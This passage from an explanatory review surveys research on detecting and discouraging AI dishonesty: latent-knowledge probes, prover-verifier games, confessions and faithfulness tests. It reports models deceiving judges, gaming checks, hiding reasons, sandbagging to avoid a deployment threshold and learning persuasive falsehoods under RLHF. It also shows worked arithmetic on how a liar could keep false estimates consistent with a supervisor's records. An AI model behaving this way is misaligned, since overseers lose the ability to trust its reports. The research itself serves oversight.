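They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes followed Alice instead of the review. In a subtler experiment, Alice classified texts by topic but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final question, but almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given. The researchers caution that the probes in the first Alice experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched.

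Burns suggested in a separate post that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could examine each one and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model trained to predict text from the internet benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They expect methods with more elaborate consistency rules to fail for the same reason, since the beliefs of a simulated person can also satisfy those rules.

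*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a partial remedy that sorts the model's internal activity into groups and adjusts each group separately to remove distracting features. This may help when a distraction divides the questions into clear groups, but it doesn't identify whose beliefs the remaining activity represents.

### Finding the most coherent set of answers

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for coherence in a model's answers instead of its internal activity. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels many statements true or false and gives the whole set of labels the score

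U = αP − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the weight given to P. Because trying every combination of labels would take far too long, the method starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It usually keeps changes that raise the score, but early on it sometimes accepts one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck.

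Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The other two are the same pair of opposite claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Of the 16 ways to label the four statements, 4 contain no contradiction. One of these marks honesty and correct code as more harmless, and another marks lying and cheating as more harmless. Both are logically consistent, but the method picks the first because the model already assigns those labels a higher probability together.

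The researchers then trained models on the resulting labels, which produced these accuracies:

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Reference or human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

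They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about as well as an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The method did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect poetic quality with the sun.

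*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods work. It treats coherence as the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, and relates this to the length of the set's shortest description. A set with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits to describe, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 20. A false set of answers therefore takes longer to describe than the true one if the model already gives it a lower probability. If the model gives a popular myth a higher probability than the truth, the myth has the shorter description. The proof that these methods succeed covers only cases where the model's existing expectations are close to the truth.

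### Tests with misleading features

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that much simpler methods did nearly as well as internal coherence maximization. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correct ones. Reusing the model's predictions as examples for the next round, and removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of it. On these tasks, the model apparently needed to learn little more than what kind of answer people wanted.

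They also had trouble reproducing the original method. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They found that the test on misconceptions had leaked some of the answers, because it required the model to give the same label to statements with the same correct label, even if those statements contradicted each other. For example, the claims that Europe's largest non-capital city is London, Rome, Moscow or Saint Petersburg had to be labeled all true or all false, so a model that could reject one of them could reject the rest.

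In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and the method of reusing predictions on harder data. When they added a character's agreement to one of two mathematical solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident on statements of political opinion as on mathematics, even though the opinions had no correct answer.

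These failures may go unnoticed, because developers who have no correct answers for a task can't tell whether the most coherent labels follow the truth or something else. Canavan and colleagues did not test models that deliberately interfere with the method.

### A consistent false story

Farquhar's objection about simulated people applies to a model's answers as well as its internal activity. A model can answer every question as a sincere person with one mistaken belief would. Its answers will then agree with each other, no matter how many the supervisor compares.

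Copies of the model can give the same false account without communicating. Cross-examination can expose copies that each make up their own details, but copies that all follow the rule "answer as someone who believes the bridge will open on time" will tend to give the same details.

Such a story may take little extra work. *Did you lie?* warns that some prompts, such as those that ask for role-play, may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. The model would then not have to hold back the truth the way a human liar does. Researchers working on eliciting a model's latent knowledge have therefore considered penalizing extra computation as well as inconsistency. But this won't discourage a false story that takes no more computation than the truth.

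The story becomes harder to maintain when the supervisor can check some of it against the world. Suppose records of similar bridges show that 38% stay within budget, and the supervisor accepts the model's estimates of 80% for on-time bridges and 20% for late ones. The chance of opening on time must then be

(0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30,

which exposes the claim of 70%. Here a fact the supervisor can check has settled a question that the supervisor couldn't check directly.

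A prepared liar can still avoid detection by changing the other two estimates, which requires solving only one equation. If it says that 50% of on-time bridges and 10% of late ones stay within budget, then 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.38, which matches the records again. The supervisor would need separate records for on-time and late bridges to rule this out.

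## Explanations and proofs a weaker checker can follow

A false story can be perfectly consistent, so a supervisor may also require the model to justify each answer to a checker, which may be a person, a smaller model or a simple program. Any argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. A lying model has to invent an argument and put the flaw where the checker will miss it, while an honest model that reached a true conclusion by reasoning can give the reasons it already has.

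Some true answers have no reasons that anyone can state. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of faces, which people recognize easily without being able to explain how. When reasons can be stated, the extra effort that lying takes depends on how good the checker is.

### When a computer checks every step

A program that checks formal proofs is the best possible checker. A formal proof uses a language exact enough for the program to check each step against a fixed list of axioms and rules. If the axioms are true and the rules lead only from true statements to true ones, the system is sound. False statements then have no proofs, so even a liar with unlimited computing power can't find one.

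Although false answers can't be proved, an honest model may still fail to prove a true one. The proof may be extremely hard to find, and in any consistent system that covers ordinary arithmetic, some true statements have no proof at all.

A proof checker checks every line of a proof, so it will catch a single flaw that random checks could easily miss in a long argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof, written by Claude in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof had 129 pages, and mathematicians needed months to verify it.

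Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. Apart from that, they only need to read the statement the model proved, which can fit on one line even for a theorem as hard to prove as Fermat's Last Theorem.

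### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Statements about software are much longer. Proving that a program is free of bugs used to take years of expert work, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

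EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal statement about the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, a proof checker, verified them. Unlike fuzz tests, which try only some inputs, these proofs cover every input under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

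*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that would take a person almost six years to read at one line per second without a break.

Claude's proofs establish that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't show that the libraries have no security holes, since a program that sent the user's password to a stranger and then exited normally could still meet this standard. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may have other bugs.

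People also have to trust the formal description of the machine. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. People therefore have to trust only one line for every 250 the computer checks, but a mistake in one of the trusted lines could make a valid proof misleading.

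### Proving the wrong statement

A model that writes both the specification and the proof can replace the intended statement with an easier one. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose a one-line change weakens the specification so that it requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets the weaker specification, and the checker will accept the proof.

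Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt another team's system for writing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, to see how much a successful check can leave out. On 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal guarantee about their result, and only 1.9% contained one that referred to a separately defined requirement.

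The missing promises don't mean that the programs were wrong or that the model was trying to deceive anyone. The instructions put the expected results in tests. Dafny assumes these tests pass during verification and checks them only when the program runs. A promise can also be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. Still, a user who learned only that Dafny had "verified" a program would know very little about whether it worked as intended.

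Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program without such a reference. On two other sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed tests the system hadn't seen. Some of their specifications probably didn't capture what the problem asked for, though a failed test doesn't prove this was the cause.

A specification can also leave out cases that matter. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a collection of verified programming tasks, a model's specification required k to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list. The task also allowed k to equal that number, so a proof based on this requirement would not cover that case.

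A supervisor can test a specification by giving it answers known to be wrong. For example, a good specification for finding the largest number in a list should reject 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. But such tests may miss a case nobody thought of. The proof prevents lies about the formal statement, so a liar would do better to mistranslate what people want into that statement.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

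Most answers can't be translated into a formal language. Prover-verifier games instead train a model, the verifier, to check arguments in ordinary language. Anil, Zhang and colleagues first connected these games with AI alignment in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). They proved that some versions lead to better equilibria than others, and got promising results in toy experiments.

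The outcome depends partly on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. A prover that goes first can give the same vague argument for every claim. If 70% of the claims are true, the verifier does best by accepting them all. If the verifier first commits to accepting only arguments it can check, the prover has to provide such arguments to get its claims accepted.

Kirchner's team at OpenAI played such a game with models from the GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems with known answers. One large model played two kinds of prover. The helpful prover tried to write correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and the sneaky prover tried to write wrong ones that did. The team had two goals:

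- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

A trained verifier can only approximate a sound proof system, which rejects every false proof by design. The researchers could test the verifier against only a few kinds of attack.

Each round of training had three steps:

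1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to convince this verifier, with instructions to be helpful or sneaky chosen at random.
3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's examples, then restarted both models from their original state for the next round.

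In the most successful version, the prover wrote several solutions to each problem and lost one point for any that the verifier scored below average. For the others, it gained or lost the amount by which the score exceeded the average, depending on whether the solution suited its role. Suppose four solutions score 3, 1, 0 and −2, so the average is 0.5. The helpful prover then receives:

| Verifier's score | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
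|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | −1 | −1 |

The two columns are reversed for the sneaky prover. The helpful prover gets a smaller reward for a correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier than for a wrong one that is slightly convincing. A reward that put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognize mistakes.

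### How much training a convincing lie takes

This experiment gives an unusually direct measure of how much work lying takes. The team counted the training steps the sneaky prover needed before its wrong solutions convinced the verifier as much as the helpful prover's correct ones. The number increased from round to round.

The two provers shared one model, which might have affected this result, so the team also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding until round 4. The effort needed to fool the verifier therefore depended on its ability and on how many earlier lies it had learned from.

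A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases. Debate relies on an opponent as capable as the liar, but an equally capable checker may be a disadvantage in this game.

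The sneaky prover's mistakes also became more subtle. The researchers had GPT-4 rate small parts of each wrong solution. Over the rounds, the average rating rose but the rating of the worst part stayed very low, meaning that a mostly sound solution contained one bad step. In one later example, that step translated the problem's words into the wrong equation. A liar can also mistranslate a problem into formal language, and every later step of the formal proof may still be correct.

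### The cost of readability

To find out whether people could follow the solutions, Kirchner's team gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. They first tested a prover rewarded only for correct answers, which gave it no incentive to show people why those answers were right. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions.

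As training in the prover-verifier game progressed, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the prover trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call a "legibility tax".

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the legibility tax, because they used the same text as both the model's reasoning and its explanation. Instead, one model could solve the problem however works best, and another could turn the result into a readable argument. This might also be safer, since pressure to make its reasoning look good could teach a model to hide its intentions.

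Solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to judge, which surprised the team. The sneaky prover's skill at misleading the small model seemed to carry over to people too, because contractors judged its solutions less accurately in later rounds. That result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the game trains one model both to explain the truth and to hide mistakes, and changing the instruction switches it between the two.

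Computing the rewards also required the correct answers, so for tasks without an answer key, the researchers could only hope that the prover would keep behaving as it had in training.

### Learning to be convincing when wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when training rewards human approval. One model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. To imitate human approval, the team rewarded the question-answering model using a separate model trained on people's ratings, either general preferences between chatbot replies or judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests on average.

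The researchers then hired 35 people to judge answers about texts and 10 students to judge programs. The models' accuracy had barely improved, but people approved of their work more often.

| Task and source of the reward | Increase in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Texts, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
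| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before training, the first model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. In one case, it began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. Training made its false arguments more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, more believable. The contradictions should have made false answers hard to defend, but they seem to have come from a lack of training.

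The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read, so judges relied more on running tests. Its wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote. In one example, the judge caught the original model's mistake but missed the trained model's, even though the trained model's program passed fewer of the full set of tests (26.8%, compared with 58.3%). Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so a lack of effort doesn't explain the mistakes they missed.

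When the team rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The persuasive mistakes therefore came from the reward, not simply from further training.

Kirchner's team saw something similar when they rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover's accuracy fell below 20% as it found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Later verifiers, trained on these solutions, usually took longer to fool. In Wen's experiment, the source of the reward never learned from its mistakes, so tricks that fooled it kept working.

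The time limits also made deception easier. Judges had three minutes per question, but each text was about 5,000 tokens long and would take about 15 minutes to read. The answer key came from people who had no time limit. The experiment shows that persuasive falsehoods can take little effort to produce when the checker is in a hurry. Companies often collect ratings under similar time pressure.

Wen and colleagues also tested a probe of the models' internal activity. This method had been almost perfect at recognizing flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen's models. One possible reason is that these models were not hiding a truth they knew, in which case they also avoided much of the effort that lying is supposed to take.

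### Reasons the model didn't use

A model can give a sound argument for an answer it reached another way. This doesn't matter for a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how it was found. The model's actual reasoning is important when the supervisor wants to know what influenced a decision, such as why a model recommended one job applicant over another.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes early experiments in which suggesting a wrong answer, or reordering the options, changed a model's answer but not its stated reasons. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models given the correct answer as a hint often invent a derivation for it without mentioning the hint. They also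 sometimes correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written reasoning.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, do only somewhat better. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that they mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study tested only hints about what the user believed.

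A false explanation of this kind seems to take no extra effort. The hint gives the model an answer, and making up a derivation takes no more words than admitting that the model followed the hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. The written reasoning must determine the answer, include everything in the question that influenced the answer, and be necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. The last condition exposes explanations that a model adds after reaching its answer. If someone inserts a serious mistake into the reasoning and the model still gives the same answer, the model probably didn't need that reasoning.

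On hard tasks, a model may be unable to find the answer without writing out its working. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model could not do well without it. A model that replaced its real working with a false account would then risk getting the task wrong. On easier tasks, a model can settle on an answer early and keep writing for show. One study cited in the paper calls this "performative" reasoning.

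### What makes a false explanation expensive

Fixed definitions make lying harder because a liar can't change what a word means. If "the largest number in the list" means a member of the list that is at least as great as every other member, nobody can defend 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. A liar has much more freedom with a word like "secure" until someone states which attacks a program must withstand.

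Breaking an explanation into small steps helps only if the checker can recognize a bad step and examines enough of the steps. In DeepMind's training runs, numbered steps alone did not stop the generator from learning to fool the judge.

An explanation is also harder to fake if it predicts what the model will do in other cases. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes testing an explanation by changing the factor the model called decisive. Suppose a model says it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low. The supervisor can raise the income and ask again. If the model still refuses and gives no other reason, the first explanation was false or incomplete. To pass many such tests, a lying model has to make its decisions follow the false reason, which may defeat the purpose of the lie.

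Length and fluency do little to make lying harder, because a model can produce both with almost no effort. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, assertive or flattering. Length can even help a liar when the checker's time is limited. A checker with 45 seconds has nine seconds per step for a five-step solution, but only three for a fifteen-step one.

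## Rewarding models for reporting what they know and did

A checker can follow every step of an explanation and still miss a fact that the model left out. Two proposals try to get models to report such facts, one about the world and the other about their own conduct. Neither uses an opponent, and both assume that honest reporting is the easiest way for a model to earn reward in training.

### The diamond in the vault

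Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the machinery and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them.

Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the fake or the tampering, so the information is somewhere in the system. The problem is to get it out.

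The obvious approach is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on situations simple enough for them to know the answer. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- **The direct translator** finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
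- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator's is that it is still there. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator even scores better in training, because it copies those mistakes.

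Unlike an ordinary liar, the human simulator never needs to work out where the diamond is.

### Harder training questions

Training on cases that would fool an observer can separate the two reporters. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. An operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. If the operator supplies the training answers, a reporter that imitates the observer will get this case wrong.

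But a reporter could instead imitate a very thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. It would pass the training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants trained through debate might teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be enough even if debate worked as intended, because explaining something can take far more computation than learning to predict it. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation than training one only to predict its shape. The predictor could then always contain knowledge that people had not had time to learn.

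### Charging the reporter for computation

If both reporters give the same answers in training, something other than their answers has to decide between them. Training can minimize

L(r) + λC(r),

where L(r) measures reporter r's mistakes on the training questions, C(r) is the computation it uses, and λ sets the price of computation. When both reporters make no mistakes, the cheaper one wins.

A good reason to expect this to be the direct translator is that the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the whole scene to answer even one question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed.

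But looking up the answer may also take a lot of computation. Suppose imitating a person takes a billion operations, and translation takes one operation for every thousand variables in the predictor. With 10 billion variables, translation takes 10 million operations, a hundredth as many as imitation. With 10 trillion variables, it takes 10 billion operations, ten times as many as imitation. The number of operations the human simulator needs depends on how people think, so it need not rise as the predictor grows.

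Translation could continue to take less computation if the training questions required very hard reasoning from the video, because the predictor would already have done that reasoning and the translator could reuse it. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising than their earlier ideas, but they don't know how to find suitable questions. Neither reporter could answer some hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says.

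"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for how far into the predictor's calculations it has to read. The predicted video comes at the very end, so a reporter that simulates what a human would believe should have to read further than one that translates what the predictor knows. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the robber may or may not take it. A reporter that reads no further than it has to would answer "safe" at that point.

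### Charging for inconsistency

A person could also compare the reporter's answers across many situations. For example, two nearly identical plans might both involve tampering that is obvious on one video and invisible on the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably a human simulator.

To avoid contradicting itself, a dishonest reporter would have to check each answer against its answers in other situations. If it can't predict which answers people will compare, the number of possibilities grows exponentially, and answering honestly might take the least computation.

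The counterexample is a reporter that works out which answers will look consistent to people, much like a model that answers every question from one false but coherent point of view. The work this takes depends mostly on what people can check, so for a large enough predictor it could again be less work than translation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

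In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited other people to try. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea was to penalize sudden changes in the reporter's answers. For example, in a series of thefts, a robber might put up a screen showing a picture of the untouched room, faster each time. Once the screen goes up between two frames of the video, the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", though the robbery has hardly changed. The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in something like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would jump too.

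All these counterexamples are imagined. The researchers reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that works however capable AI systems become. The counterexamples therefore show that honest translation doesn't always take the least effort, but not which reporter training would find in a real system. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a method meeting this standard exists.

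### Confessions with a separate reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more practical method, which OpenAI tried on a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request and earns a reward for the answer in the usual way.
2. A further message asks it for a confession.
3. The model lists the instructions and constraints it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.
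4. A judge model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for cheating and can earn a second reward by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where people can turn themselves in and keep what they gained.

The judge has no answer key, so a model could try to fool it too. Barak and colleagues expect models to confess honestly because honesty is "the path of least resistance". In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a program that only appears to work, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model is then asked to confess, a denial might also succeed half the time, so honesty earns more if the judge accepts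 honest confessions more often than that. If the judge accepts 90% of them, for instance, honesty earns an average reward of 0.9 and denial 0.5.

They argue that honest confessions should succeed so often because a model that cheated on purpose can show exactly what it did, and the judge then has to check only that instead of searching the whole answer for problems.

This reasoning is convincing when the judge has a fair chance of recognizing a false denial, but it weakens as the cheating gets harder to detect. If a judge accepts 95% of honest confessions but would accept 97% of false denials, the model gets more reward on average by denying that it cheated, even if the confession is very easy to write.

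### What the model admitted

OpenAI tested the premise by using a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts with a set number of words per sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one case, the model had to write a letter from a chef that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it wrote that it had tried to alternate the lengths, labelled the sentences, and failed to meet the requirement.

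During training, the judge became worse at noticing when answers broke the rules. Confessions to broken rules became more accurate, approaching 100%, even though the same weak model judged them. This is good evidence for the premise when the judge can easily confirm an admission, such as a wrong word count. Sabotage that the judge doesn't understand would be much harder to confirm.

OpenAI also ran tests designed to provoke several kinds of misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or overlooked about a fifth of its misbehaviour.

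Most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A reward for honesty can't fix this, since the model doesn't know it has anything to admit.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed a requirement, rather than that it wasn't sure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In this test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed confessions there, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid crossing the threshold.

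### False confessions and other criticisms

A model could also confess to things it hasn't done. Barak and colleagues found that when no misbehaviour had occurred, the model usually said so or didn't mention the subject, even before training. OpenAI attributes most false confessions and most missed ones to honest confusion.

False confessions may be a bigger problem when researchers ask a model about hidden goals without first training it to confess. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned 14 models that each had an implanted quirk. How often the models confessed varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. Detailed confessions can also be as easy to invent as detailed alibis. A comparison model without an implanted quirk "confessed" to specific goals, such as maximizing engagement or collecting data, and the details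 depended largely on what the researchers had asked.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises a different concern, that confession training could in theory make a model's ordinary work worse because it changes the same weights, or internal settings, that the model uses for that work. The paper instead proposes training honest reporting into a small add-on that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer. This protects the model's performance but doesn't by itself make the reports more accurate.

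Confessions also cover only what someone has thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues compared them with monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In many of their tests, a monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. Those tests mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which is not the kind of wrongdoing confessions were meant to reveal.

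The confession judge faces the same problem as the people training the vault's reporter. If the judge can't tell what happened, it will reward the most believable account. A model could then learn to confess whatever the judge would expect and leave out anything else it did.

### Measuring the work of lying inside a model

Both proposals would be more promising if false reports took models more work than true ones. The experiment by Morales and colleagues suggests that they do, since three models reasoned longer when told to lie, but how much longer depended on the question. Gemma had the smallest gap. When it reasoned before answering, it used 22.7% more tokens to lie than to tell the truth on questions about applying a rule. There was no significant difference on questions about what is generally true or believed, such as how most people define fraud. Gemma also skipped written reasoning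 for 28.4% of questions when told to be truthful, compared with 5.8% when told to lie.

Some of the extra reasoning was about which false answer would be most convincing, and a model that lied on its own initiative might also reason about that. Some was about whether the instruction to lie was a safety test, which such a model would have no reason to consider.

Morales and colleagues cite one analysis of unprompted lies, in which Taylor and Bergen (2026) found that four models reasoned longer when they misrepresented their own actions. This is closer to what a supervisor needs to know, but lying didn't necessarily cause the longer reasoning. A difficult situation could make a model both reason longer and be more likely to lie.

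A lie can also take extra work without taking longer. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told a small Llama model to lie when answering simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. While processing the few formatting markers between the user's question and its reply, the model was already computing possible false answers, such as Sydney and Melbourne.

The researchers then switched off some of the model's components at those positions. The model lost much of its ability to lie and often told the truth instead, while truthful answers depended much less on the same components. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the parts that move information between words, reduced lying to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes. A second small model, from the Qwen family, gave similar results.

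So these lies needed processing that the truth did not. But the model runs the same layers for every token, and it would have processed the formatting markers anyway. A one-word lie takes about as much total computation as a one-word truth, so a penalty on running time would not discourage it.

### How stable dishonest answers are

Yuan and colleagues, who did not tell their models to lie, found that dishonest advice on their dilemmas was easier to overturn than honest advice. Part of this difference may reflect how often the models were honest. They favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning first. If every dilemma had the same 80% chance of an honest answer each time, asking again would overturn 80% of the dishonest answers and only 20% of the honest ones, even if dishonesty were not especially fragile.

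Another of their tests is less open to this objection. They took pairs of responses that recommended the same thing and gradually blended the model's internal activity from one to the other. One Gemma model favoured the honest option throughout all 192 blends between honest responses, but stopped favouring the dishonest option partway through 31 of the 192 blends between dishonest responses. A small Qwen model showed a difference only after the researchers added noise, and it was modest. Dishonest advice seems less stable in some models, though the size of the difference varies.

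The written reasoning gave little warning of dishonest advice. Another model read the reasoning, with any statement of the final choice removed, and tried to predict the recommendation. It was right about 97% of the time when the advice was honest, but only about 53% when it was dishonest, which is hardly better than guessing. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons. Any extra work these models did to reach a dishonest recommendation did not show in the text.

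Yuan's team found that longer reasoning made models more honest, and Morales's team found that models reasoned longer when they lied. These findings can both be true because the experiments had different setups. Yuan's team often set the amount of reasoning and let the models choose what to recommend. In the experiments by Morales's team, the models were told whether to lie but could reason for as long as they chose. A model can need extra steps to follow an instruction to lie and still be less likely to choose dishonesty when it reasons for longer.

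### Whether capability or practice makes lying easier

None of these experiments tested the same model at different sizes, or before and after practice at lying. Huan and colleagues found that larger models and models with better reasoning tell more convincing lies, but they didn't measure whether those lies took less effort. In Morales's experiment, two small models had the smallest and largest gaps between lies and truth, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B fell in between. Three models from different developers are too few to show whether the gap changes with size.

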